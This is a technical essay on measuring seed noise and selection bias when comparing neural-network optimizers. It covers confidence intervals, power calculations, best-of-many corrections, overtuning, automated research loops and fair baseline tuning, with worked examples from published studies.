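Pham and colleagues trained six image classifiers in many software environments, 16 times in each setting. Even with fixed seeds, the accuracy of WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100 ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. The standard deviation was 0.7 points, compared with 0.8 with free seeds, so fixing the seeds hardly reduced the variation. In another pair of networks, the better one averaged 91.2% and the worse one 90.3%. But the better network's worst run scored 90.4% and the worse network's best run scored 91.4%, so a comparison of one run each could have shown a one-point lead for the wrong network. The test sets had only 2,500 images, which made all these spreads larger than they would be on the usual 10,000.

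In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) tried 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, an image dataset with ten classes, training for 30 seconds per run. Accuracy ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. Another 500 runs, each twice as long, had a standard deviation of 0.20 points. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using 50 seeds for each network, and found standard deviations of about 0.1 points. Full training is probably noisier, because all 50 runs of a network started from almost the same weights. Bouthillier and colleagues had covered a wider variety of tasks, but according to Picard they used smaller datasets and only 200 runs.

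Ordinary noise explains Picard's widest range, 1.82 points. Ten thousand draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.23 span about 1.8 points on average, while 16 draws span about 0.8. The standard deviation is a better summary than the range because it doesn't grow with the number of runs. The range matters when someone reports only the best run, which the next section covers.

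### Lucky scores and better models

A run that scores well may have produced a better model, or one that merely suits the particular images in the test set. To find out which, Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. At the longest, 64 epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and some seeds exceeded 95%.

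Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The 64-epoch runs that scored in the top quarter on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so their seeds had hardly produced better models.

The same data give an estimate of how much the models really differ. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that misclassify image $i$. If a run's errors on different images are independent, like tosses of differently weighted coins, then the variance of its accuracy on $N$ images is

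$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For the 64-epoch runs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Jordan proves that the excess of the observed variance over the predicted variance, slightly rescaled, is an unbiased estimate of the variance in accuracy on the underlying distribution, meaning an unlimited supply of similar images. The resulting standard deviation is only 0.033 points. A similar analysis of 1,000 ImageNet runs gave 0.034.

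Retraining in the hope of a better model is therefore pointless here, but comparing optimizers still requires repeated runs. Even if every run is equally good, the difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of $0.149\sqrt{2}$, or 0.21 points. Averaging more runs or using more test images would reduce this noise. With 40,000 images, the standard deviation for one run would fall to about 0.08.

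True accuracy varies more between short runs. After four epochs, the observed standard deviation was 0.56 points, while independent errors would have produced 0.22. Jordan estimates that the models' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.52 points, which a larger test set cannot reduce. Unstable training also makes true accuracy vary. When Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 2.08 points for the larger model and 0.21 for the smaller. Doubling the classifier's best learning rate also multiplied the variance in true accuracy by five. A new optimizer can therefore be noisier than its baseline, so the investigator has to measure the noise of both.

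In language-model pretraining, the validation set is usually so large that its finite size adds little noise. Suppose two runs' losses on a token typically differ by 0.5 nats, independently from token to token. Over the speedrun's 10.5 million validation tokens, this would move the average difference by only about 0.00015. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports a spread about ten times as large, 0.00145, over ten runs in the speedrun's main contest. Most of that spread must reflect real differences between the trained models.

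### Noise measured in 2026

Estimates of run-to-run noise for language models vary widely. Thomas obtained test losses of 3.692, 3.673 and 3.654 from three seeds, so the seed alone moved the loss by up to 0.038. Gradient clipping, which limits unusually large gradients, had improved the loss by 0.014.

Thomas also varied the seed for the initial weights and the seed for the rest of training separately, and concluded that the weights matter a lot and the rest very little. The raw losses don't support such a large difference. Two of the three published variances are sums of squares that Thomas forgot to divide by the number of runs. The recomputed standard deviations are 0.0085 for the weights and 0.0061 for the rest, and with three runs each, the difference could easily be chance.

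Fine-tuning can be far noisier. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained language models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between recipes. Then they retrained one recipe with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect they had been studying.

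| Measured by | What was trained | Runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | CIFAR-10 classifier, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.15 points |
| Picard | CIFAR-10 classifier, one minute | 500 | 0.20 points |
| djdumpling | Small language model, speedrun | 10 | 0.0015 nats |
| Thomas | Language model, 163 million weights | 3 | 0.019 nats |
| Dufour and colleagues | Image generator | 25 | 1.3% of the FID |
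| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Greek reasoning, fine-tuning | 3 | 4.4 points |

The two language-model pretraining figures differ by a factor of 13, although the models are similar in size. Part of the difference may be chance, since one figure comes from only three runs, but an investigator still shouldn't take $\sigma$ from someone else's setup.

### Turning runs into an interval

For $n$ runs with scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and mean $\bar x$, the estimate of $\sigma$ and the standard error of the mean are

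$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2}{n-1}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ corrects for measuring the deviations from the runs' own mean. With three runs, dividing by $n$ makes $s$ 18% smaller.

To compare optimizers A and B without assuming that they are equally noisy, the usual choice is Welch's interval:

$$\bar x_A-\bar x_B \;\pm\; t_\nu\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A}+\frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\left(s_A^2/n_A+s_B^2/n_B\right)^2}{\dfrac{(s_A^2/n_A)^2}{n_A-1}+\dfrac{(s_B^2/n_B)^2}{n_B-1}}$$

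The multiplier $t_\nu$ comes from Student's t-distribution and allows for the uncertainty in $s$. For a 95% interval, it is 4.30 when $\nu$ is 2, 2.78 when $\nu$ is 4, and close to 1.96 when the number of runs is very large.

If both optimizers use the same list of seeds, the investigator can instead take the difference $d_i$ for each seed and compute

$$\bar d \;\pm\; t_{n-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \sigma_d^2 = \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

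Pairing helps if the correlation $\rho$ between the two optimizers' scores is positive, as can happen when some initial weights suit both. It helps little if the runs diverge so quickly that their scores are nearly uncorrelated despite the shared seed. The investigator should choose between the two intervals before seeing the results.

#### Errors from the test set

A model with accuracy $p$ on $N$ test images has a binomial standard error of

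$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

At 95% accuracy on 10,000 test images, the standard error from the finite test set is 0.22 points. It measures how far the test accuracy may lie from the accuracy on all similar images. More seeds don't reduce it, because every run is scored on the same images. But when two models share a test set, much of this error cancels in the difference between their accuracies.

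McNemar's test makes use of that by counting only the images on which exactly one model is right. If the new model alone is right on $b$ images and the baseline alone on $c$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Jordan's figures imply that two 64-epoch runs differing only in their seed disagree in this sense on about 420 of the 10,000 images. With $b=225$ and $c=195$, the new model leads by 0.3 points, but the statistic is only 2.14.

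McNemar's test compares two trained models, and whether its result extends to the optimizers depends on the run-to-run noise. For the 64-epoch runs it extends quite well, because errors are nearly independent and the models are nearly equal in quality. For the four-epoch runs, the actual scatter is about two and a half times what the test assumes, so at the 5% level the test would find a significant difference in roughly 44% of pairs that differ only in their seed.

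### How many runs to plan

Before running anything, the investigator should decide on $\delta$, the smallest lead worth detecting. With $n$ runs per optimizer, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To count as significant, an observed lead must exceed $z_{\alpha/2}$ standard errors. To reach that mark with probability $1-\beta$, the true lead has to lie another $z_\beta$ standard errors above it. Setting $\delta = (z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

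$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. Picard's longer runs had a $\sigma$ of 0.2 points, so detecting a lead of 0.1 points takes

$$n \approx \frac{2\times 2.8^2\times 0.2^2}{0.1^2} \approx 63$$

runs per optimizer, or 126 in all. At one minute each, they take about two hours on one GPU. A lead as large as $\sigma$ itself needs about 16 runs per optimizer, and one a quarter as large as $\sigma$ needs about 250. If the scores are paired with a correlation of 0.5, half as many runs are enough.

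Many investigators can't run this many seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos needed about 11 seeds per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect and about 40 for a smaller one, but couldn't run that many for either. The formula also assumes roughly normal noise, which doesn't describe their results well, since two runs were almost equal and the third collapsed. When runs can collapse, investigators should report how often they fail as well as the average, because the average alone can't distinguish a slightly worse optimizer from an unreliable one.

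### Three seeds in the SF-NorMuon comparison

*Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (Apte, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compares four optimizers on a language model with 125 million weights, using three seeds per optimizer and 5,000 steps per run. NorMuon is a version of Muon that also evens out step sizes across neurons. SF-NorMuon is its schedule-free version, and SF-AdamW is the Schedule-Free AdamW described earlier. The last two columns below are calculated from the losses.

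| Optimizer | Seed 1337 | Seed 1338 | Seed 1339 | Mean | $s$ | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.354 | 3.348 | 3.348 | 3.350 | 0.0035 | ±0.009 |
| NorMuon | 3.292 | 3.305 | 3.304 | 3.300 | 0.0072 | ±0.018 |
| SF-AdamW | 3.399 | 3.398 | 3.403 | 3.400 | 0.0026 | ±0.007 |
| SF-NorMuon | 3.318 | 3.320 | 3.316 | 3.318 | 0.0020 | ±0.005 |

Apte and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.006 for NorMuon, apparently because they divided by $n$. They conclude that the differences between optimizers are not noise, because the gaps are several times the standard deviation and the optimizers rank in the same order on every seed. The intervals support this conclusion more strongly for some pairs of optimizers than for others.

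| Comparison | Difference in mean loss | Welch's 95% interval | Paired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW minus NorMuon | 0.050 | 0.035 to 0.065 | 0.023 to 0.076 |
| AdamW minus SF-NorMuon | 0.032 | 0.025 to 0.039 | 0.022 to 0.042 |
| SF-NorMuon minus NorMuon | 0.018 | 0.001 to 0.034 | −0.001 to 0.036 |

Both versions of Muon beat AdamW by more than seed noise can explain. NorMuon's lead over SF-NorMuon is less certain. Welch's interval barely excludes zero and the paired interval includes it, so three seeds can't rule out that the two are equally good, or that the true gap is twice the measured one. Seed 1337, which was used for the main comparison, gave a gap of 0.026, while the two added seeds gave 0.015 and 0.012. The optimizers finished in the same order on all three seeds, but that is weak evidence by itself, because if two optimizers were equally good, one of them would still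 win on all three seeds a quarter of the time.

The noise estimates are very uncertain. A standard deviation from three runs has a 95% interval from about half the estimate to more than six times it. For NorMuon, that interval is 0.004 to 0.045. Three seeds are also too few to reliably reveal rare failures. An optimizer that fails in one run out of five completes three runs without failing about half the time.

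One remedy is to assume that all four optimizers have the same $\sigma$ and pool their variances. The pooled estimate of $\sigma$ is 0.0043 and $t$ falls to 2.31, so the interval for NorMuon's lead over SF-NorMuon becomes 0.009 to 0.026, well above zero. But NorMuon's variance in the table is 13 times SF-NorMuon's, and there are too few runs to tell whether that difference is due to chance. Running two more seeds would be better. If the spread stayed the same, the paired interval would shrink to half its width, mostly because $t$ would drop from 4.30 to 2.78.

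### The significance rule of the nanoGPT track

The speedrun's optimizer track has to decide whether an entry really reaches a loss of 3.28 or just had a good seed. According to the copy of the rules in *Leaderboard*, a single run must finish below 3.275, and the average $\bar x$ of $n$ runs must satisfy $(3.28-\bar x)/\sqrt n < 0.005$. The formula must be a misprint, because an average loss of 3.5 would satisfy it. The version that agrees with the single-run rule is

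$$(3.28-\bar x)\sqrt n > 0.005$$

It follows from the standard error. If the optimizer's true average loss were exactly 3.28, the average of $n$ runs would scatter around that value with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. To make a lucky pass unlikely, the average has to lie at least $z_\alpha$ of these standard deviations below the target:

$$3.28-\bar x > \frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

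Multiplying by $\sqrt n$ gives the rule, with 0.005 in place of $z_\alpha\sigma$. One run must beat the target by 0.005, four runs by 0.0025 on average and 25 runs by 0.001. Extra runs reduce the number of steps in the official score. If the loss falls by 0.001 every 15 steps, a margin of 0.005 adds 75 steps and a margin of 0.001 adds only 15.

According to a copy of the speedrun repository's rules, the main contest instead requires entrants to provide enough runs to show $p<0.01$. The optimizer track can accept a single run only because its threshold is based on an assumed value of $\sigma$. If djdumpling's $\sigma$ of 0.00145 holds on this track too, then the 0.005 margin is 3.4 standard deviations, and an optimizer whose true average is exactly 3.28 would pass about three times in 10,000.

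The threshold may have changed since then. Prime Intellect treats two results as valid, one with a margin of 0.00439 over 31 runs and another with 0.00446 over eight. These margins are so similar that they likely already include the factor $\sqrt n$. If they do, both would fail at 0.005, and the limit in use was perhaps 0.004, which would still be stricter than $p<0.01$ with the same $\sigma$.

Passing the test shows that an entry reaches 3.28 in the stated number of steps, but not that it beats the previous record. Prime Intellect's two agents finished at 2,930 and 2,950 steps. At the rate assumed above, that 20-step gap corresponds to a loss difference of 0.0013. With a $\sigma$ of 0.00145, you need about 19 runs of each entry to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

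### When only one large run is affordable

Apte and colleagues also trained a model of 772 million weights, for up to 120,000 steps. They couldn't afford to repeat these runs, so they judged them by the noise they had measured on the small model. With one run per optimizer and a borrowed estimate $s_{\text{small}}$, a gap is significant if it exceeds

$$t_\nu\,\sqrt2\;s_{\text{small}}$$

where $\nu$ now depends on the number of small runs. The pooled estimate of 0.0043 makes this limit 0.014. SF-NorMuon's lead over AdamW on the large model was 0.049, 0.039 and 0.022 at three training lengths, all above the limit. Noise is only one of the terms in the gap, though, and the large AdamW runs reused settings from the small model, which is a matter for the section on tuning.

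On the 125-million-parameter model trained for 40,000 steps, SF-NorMuon reached a loss of 3.136 with its neuron-by-neuron scaling and 3.142 without it. Apte and colleagues describe this as a 12% slowdown, but a gap of 0.006 between two single runs is well within run-to-run noise.

Borrowing $\sigma$ from small runs assumes that it is no larger in the big run, and the investigator should say so next to the result. Dufour and colleagues found that the spread of FID stayed at 1–2% of its average across four model sizes and a wide range of training lengths, which supports borrowing the relative noise. Jordan's short runs were noisier than the long ones, so an estimate from short runs may even overstate the noise in a long one. But the larger BERT model was ten times as noisy as the smaller one, because its fine-tuning was unstable. Repeating runs at two small sizes would at least show whether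 the noise grows with size.

It also helps to report the largest $\sigma$ at which the lead would still be significant. For a gap $g$ between two single runs, this is $g/(1.96\sqrt2)$. SF-NorMuon's lead of 0.049 over AdamW would remain significant up to a $\sigma$ of 0.018, four times the pooled estimate. The lead of 0.022 at the longest training length would remain significant only up to 0.008, less than twice that estimate.

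## Correcting for picking the best of many runs

The intervals in the previous section are valid only if the experimenter plans the runs in advance and reports all of them. If the experimenter reports only the best of several runs, its score is too good on average by an amount $S$, the selection term, even when the harness has no errors.

### How far luck lifts the best run

Suppose that $N$ runs are equally good and that their scores scatter normally around the same average with standard deviation $\sigma$. The run that comes first is then simply the luckiest. Its expected lead over the average is

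$$\kappa_N\,\sigma, \qquad \kappa_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)^{N-1}$ is the probability that the other $N-1$ runs all fall below $x$.

| Runs | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best, in $\sigma$ | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

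Textbooks often give the approximation $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, but *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that it holds only for large $N$. For four runs, it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03.

With a $\sigma$ of 0.2 accuracy points, the best of 100 identical configurations appears to lead by 0.5 points. A significance test that ignored the other 99 runs would give this lead a one-sided p-value of 0.006. If each run had used a different value of a setting that has no effect, one value would still appear to be best. On the speedrun's optimizer track, where $\sigma$ is 0.00145 and the loss falls by 0.001 every 15 steps, the best of 100 identical configurations would appear to save about 55 steps.

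Usually the configurations do differ, and then part of the winner's lead is real. If their true quality has a standard deviation of $s$, the real part is on average

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}$$

of the winner's measured lead over the average configuration. With $s = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the best of 100 configurations leads by 0.56 points, of which only 0.11 are real. Picking the winner was still a good decision, but its score is 0.45 points too high.

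### Where selection enters a comparison

The simplest case is reporting only the best seed. Dufour and colleagues trained each of their image generators with about 20 seeds. The unluckiest seed took 2 million steps to reach an FID that the luckiest reached in 1.6 million steps with the two smaller models and 1 million with the largest. Someone who reported only those two runs could claim a 1.25x to 2x speedup without changing the method, though the gap would be smaller against a typical seed. Picking a promising seed early doesn't work well, because the ranking of seeds at 200,000 steps had a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.61 with the final ranking.

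Experimenters also pick the best of many results when they score the model on the test set after every epoch and report the best score. Neighbouring epochs have similar scores, so picking the best of 100 epochs inflates the score less than picking the best of 100 separate runs. This bias is larger for an optimizer whose score fluctuates more from epoch to epoch, so a run with a constant learning rate may gain more than one whose learning rate decays to zero. Experimenters can avoid the problem by always using the last epoch or by choosing the epoch on the validation set.

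When an experimenter picks the best configuration from a sweep with one seed per setting, the winner may be unreliable as well as lucky. In Dufour and colleagues' learning-rate sweep, the rate with the best average FID under one common way of scoring was also the highest rate tried. At that rate, three of ten runs of the smallest model diverged. An experimenter who ran a single seed would probably have seen a good score and no divergence.

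*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that tuning directly on the test set seems common in research on networks with provable resistance to small changes in the input. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for comparability, with 300 trials per method and benchmark. When they repeated the tuning for one image dataset on a validation set, the results were worse in every case. They conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated performance. But they took the validation images out of the training set, so the networks probably had a fifth less training data, which would also lower their scores.

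Testing on several datasets or metrics also raises the chance of a lucky win. If a new optimizer is no better than the baseline, testing it on ten datasets at the 5% level gives it a 22% chance of a significant win on at least one. Different metrics on the same dataset are correlated, so each extra metric raises the chance less, but the choice of metric can still change the winner. When Dufour and colleagues switched to another way of computing FID, 8 of 25 seeds moved by at least five places in the ranking.

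On a leaderboard, these selections multiply. If 50 entrants each submit the best of 20 equally good runs, the top entry is the best of 1,000 and leads the average run by 3.24σ. In practice the damage can be small. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) cites a 2019 study of Kaggle contests that found little evidence of substantial overfitting, even though entrants had scored their models on the public test set many times.

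### Overtuning

Picking the best of many runs can make the winner's score too high, even when the winner is still the best choice on the available evidence. A long search can also replace a good configuration with a worse one, which Schneider and colleagues call overtuning. At any point in a search, the leader is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the current leader's test error minus the lowest test error of any leader up to that point.

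Suppose that three successive leaders have validation errors of 10.0%, 9.5% and 9.2%, and test errors of 10.4%, 9.8% and 10.1%. The overtuning is 0.3 points, because moving from the second configuration to the third raised the test error from 9.8% to 10.1%. Dividing by the largest improvement in test error, 0.6 points, gives a relative overtuning of 0.5, so the search lost half of what it had gained. The final leader's test error is also 0.9 points above its validation error. That gap misleads anyone who uses the validation error to predict test error, but such a gap can occur even when the search has picked the right configuration.

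Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of hyperparameter searches. They excluded the roughly 38.5% of searches that had hardly improved the test score. Of the rest, about 60% showed no overtuning, and in about 10% the final choice was worse than the default or the first configuration tried. Longer searches overtuned more often, though the effect levelled off. In one collection, using 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds of overtuning.

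Three collections of neural-network searches, FCNet, LCBench and PD1, showed very little overtuning. PD1 is the closest to an optimizer comparison, because it records searches over learning rates, momentum and schedules for large networks. Overfitting to the validation data is therefore probably a minor problem when the validation set is large. The chosen settings can still suit the particular seed, and a separate test set doesn't necessarily reveal this. If a lucky seed produced a better model, that model will also score well on new data, but another run with the same settings may not.

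### Loops that keep every apparent improvement

Automated research loops make such choices hundreds of times. In autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in early 2026, an AI agent edits a training program, trains a small language model for a fixed time and keeps the edit if the validation loss falls. Fortune (2026) reports the criticism that autoresearch mostly rediscovered AutoML. AutoML is the older practice of automating the search for models and settings, and it has the same selection problem.

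If none of the agent's edits has any effect, the second run beats the first with probability 1/2, the third beats both with probability 1/3, and so on. Over 99 useless edits, the expected number that the agent keeps is

$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100} \approx 4.2$$

The log would then show about four improvements, with a total gain of about 2.5σ.

Autoresearch's progress plot appears to contain an example. In a Hacker News discussion, categoricalrift pointed out that the last "Kept Improvement" in the plot was "random seed 42 -> 137". A new seed doesn't improve the training method, so the loop had kept a lucky run. Karpathy reported that seed 137 didn't help in another session, and that the gain from a 5% warmup didn't reproduce there either.

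However, most of the progress was probably not luck. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* describes a longer run in which the agent ran about 700 experiments and found about 20 improvements. If all 700 edits had been useless, the formula above predicts only about six apparent improvements. The improvements also carried over to a model with twice as many layers, and together they cut the time to reach GPT-2's level from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. Schmid notes that this was not a controlled study.

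Hu and Tang measured how much such loops inflate scores. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type, keeping a rewrite if it scored better on a small selection set. They then scored the final instructions on 600 held-out questions. With 16 selection questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than the held-out accuracy. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, the score on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while the held-out accuracy fell by 0.6, a change within the noise. The noise came from the small number of questions and not from training seeds, so the sizes of these gaps don't carry over to optimizer comparisons, but selection inflates scores in the same way.

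A lucky best run can also hide real improvements. Suppose the current best run has a loss 0.004 below its configuration's true average. An edit that lowers the true average by 0.002 will usually look worse and be rejected. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results are consistent with it, but they didn't isolate it as the cause. Training the current best configuration again with a new seed would replace the lucky loss with a fresh measurement, but would take one extra run each time.

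### Scoring the winner afresh

Practitioners try many configurations and use the best one, so it is reasonable for a comparison to do the same. But a practitioner who later trains with the winning settings will get a new draw of the noise, and will on average see the configuration's true score. The experimenter should therefore choose the configuration by its original score, then rerun it and report the new score.

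Whether a retest needs new test data or new seeds depends on the claim. If someone intends to use the selected model without retraining it, new test data are enough. A claim about an optimizer is a claim about future training runs, so it needs new seeds. In the earlier example with 100 identical configurations, ten new runs of the winner would reduce its expected lead from 0.5 points to zero, with a standard error of 0.06. These runs would add 10% to the compute used for the search.

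Re-running several finalists takes more compute but can lead to a better choice. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, Jain and Linares (2026) built this step into an automated loop that trains networks to steer spacecraft. In a docking task, where a lower score is better, the loop's best single run scored 0.33. Over ten fresh seeds, the same configuration averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.24. Another finalist, with a wider network, averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.07 and replaced it.

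Jain and Linares also required the new average to beat the baseline average by two baseline standard deviations. The baseline averaged 8.45 with a standard deviation of 1.55, so any average below 5.35 would pass. This rule would not have distinguished between the finalists; only the runs with fresh seeds showed which configuration was unreliable.

Choosing among finalists by their new scores brings back a little of the bias. With five equally good finalists, ten seeds each and a $\sigma$ of 0.2 points, the best average is about 0.07 points too high. A final set of runs for the winner alone removes this remaining bias.

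#### Fixing the seeds and the test set in advance

Writing down the seeds before the first run takes no computing time and stops the experimenter from replacing an unlucky seed or adding seeds until the result looks good. But if the experimenter tunes on the listed seeds, the settings may come to suit them, so the final runs need a second list.

A test set that the experimenter uses only once removes overfitting to the validation data. Setting it aside leaves less data for training and validation, which matters most when data are scarce. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which holding out an extra set for the final choice made the chosen models worse. The experimenter can't reuse the test set for the same purpose, even after finding a mistake in the training code.

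Held-out text is easy to get for language models, but testing on it may remove little of the bias from picking the best run. On the speedrun's optimizer track, where entrants can reuse the scored text freely, the text's finite size adds only about 0.0001 nats of noise to each run, less than a tenth of the run-to-run noise. Picking the best of 10,000 runs would gain about 0.0004 nats from this text noise, so rerunning with new seeds matters far more there than testing on new text.

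A partial check can take few evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instruction on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This took a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget and removed the average bias in the reported gain. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so the check can expose a large exaggeration but can't confirm a small gain.

### Margins and corrections for many comparisons

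A leaderboard can require each new record to beat the old one by a minimum margin. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Bakouch (2026) describes the speedrun's statistical threshold as a guard against "seed optimization", but the threshold accounts for only one attempt. Each run has about a three in 10,000 chance of passing by luck, so an entrant who tried 100 seeds would have a 3% chance of a lucky pass, and one who tried 10,000 would almost certainly get one.

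A configuration has to beat a precisely known baseline by 3.29σ, or 0.66 points if σ is 0.2, to keep the chance of any false record among 100 equal configurations at 5%. Most smaller leads fail this test, including real ones. Karpathy's roughly 20 improvements each saved about 0.6% of the training time, and a strict margin might have rejected many of them.

The best margin also depends on how good the proposed changes usually are. If a change has an average true effect of $\mu$ and a spread of $s$, and the measured difference has independent noise with standard deviation $e$, Hu and Tang show that a single decision should require a measured gain of at least

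$$\tau = -\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}$$

For example, if changes lower accuracy by 0.1 points on average, with $s = 0.1$ and $e = 0.2$, the margin should be 0.4 points. Accepting any gain is right only if changes are neutral on average. But when Hu and Tang ran whole loops with margins calibrated in this general way, the final accuracy was no better than with a margin of zero. A larger margin may therefore do little to improve the search, and the final result still needs a fresh score.

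Any margin also depends on a good estimate of the noise. Prime Intellect gave its speedrun agents an estimate that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent made its own measurement of the noise, and these runs were concentrated at the top of the results table. This pattern may only mean that the more capable agents were also more careful.

When optimizers are compared on several datasets or metrics, the usual remedy is a correction for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten datasets each p-value has to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05. Holm's version compares the smallest p-value with 0.005, the next smallest with 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. It gives the same protection against false positives and never detects fewer real leads. With ten datasets, Bonferroni requires about 70% more runs per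 dataset to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given lead.

The count must include every test the experimenter looked at, not just those in the paper, and readers usually can't check this. The correction also leaves the size of the winning lead unchanged, so a lead that passes may be real but exaggerated.

### Expected best score against tuning budget

Instead of hiding the search behind its best result, an experimenter can show how the best score grows with the number of trials. This method comes from Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, a paper usually cited as Dodge et al. If the experimenter drew $B$ configurations at random and sorted their scores as $v_1 \le \dots \le v_B$, the estimated best score after $n$ trials is

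$$\hat{E}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i\left[\left(\frac iB\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}B\right)^n\right]$$

The term in brackets is the chance that $v_i$ is the highest of $n$ scores drawn from the list, with repeats allowed. For four trials with accuracies of 70, 72, 73 and 77, the estimate for $n=2$ is 74.4.

This is slightly too low, because the formula can draw the same trial twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimator is biased and derived an unbiased one. Averaging the best score over all pairs of different trials removes the bias and gives 74.8 in the example.

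The curves can change which method looks better. Card and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of a simple classifier and a neural network for judging the sentiment of film reviews. The simple classifier had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to ten trials, and the neural network had the higher expected accuracy for larger budgets. A table with only the two best scores would not have shown this dependence on budget.

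Computing the curves requires no extra training, only a log of every trial. The formula assumes independent draws, so the trials have to come from random search, not a search that learns from earlier results. The curves also depend on the ranges from which the experimenter drew the settings.

An expected-best curve still includes luck. Even if all configurations are equally good, it rises by 1.54σ at ten trials and by 2.51σ at 100, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise between runs. Comparing two optimizers at the same number of trials cancels this rise only if they are equally noisy. Otherwise the noisier one gains more from luck, so its chosen configuration still needs fresh runs.

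## Giving every optimizer a fair amount of tuning

Fresh runs remove the luck from a winning score, but the winning optimizer may still have been tuned better than the other. This is the unequal-tuning term $T$ in the sum above. An experimenter who spends weeks tuning a new optimizer and copies the baseline's learning rate from an old paper can measure a lead even if the two optimizers are equally good.

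Suppose two optimizers reach a loss of 3.28 at their best learning rates, and the loss rises by $0.01k^2$ when the rate is $k$ doublings away from the best. The experimenter finds the best rate for the new optimizer but runs the baseline at a quarter of its best rate, which is two doublings away, so the baseline ends at 3.32. The false lead of 0.04 is about nine times the pooled $\sigma$ of 0.0043 from the SF-NorMuon comparison, so it would easily pass a significance test.

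Many language-model papers used an undertuned AdamW baseline, with the settings that OpenAI had published for GPT-3 in 2020, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) changed only that learning rate for a model with about 100 million weights, and AdamW trained up to twice as fast. The paper also lists the speedups over AdamW that earlier papers claimed for ten optimizers: 2× for eight of them, 1.4× for one and 3× for one. Against a baseline running at half its possible speed, an optimizer with no advantage appears 2× faster, and one with a true speedup of 1.2× appears 2.4× faster.

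### Search spaces and tuning costs in earlier studies

In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam gave worse validation accuracy than SGD on every workload they tried. They tuned only the learning rate and its decay, and left Adam's other settings at their defaults. Choi, Shallue and colleagues argued in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019) that this limited tuning could explain the result, because Adam contains SGD with momentum as a special case.

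The link between the two is the constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator of Adam's update. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than the typical gradient, then

$$\frac{\hat m_t}{\epsilon+\sqrt{\hat v_t}} \approx \frac{\hat m_t}{\epsilon}$$

Take two weights with typical gradients of 0.1 and 0.001. With the usual $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, Adam divides their updates by about 0.1 and 0.001, so the divisors differ by a factor of 100. With an $\epsilon$ of 10, it divides by 10.1 and 10.001. Both weights then have practically the same learning rate, as in SGD with momentum, and a larger $\eta$ makes up for the division by 10. (The learning-rate schedule also has to cancel Adam's correction for the early steps.)

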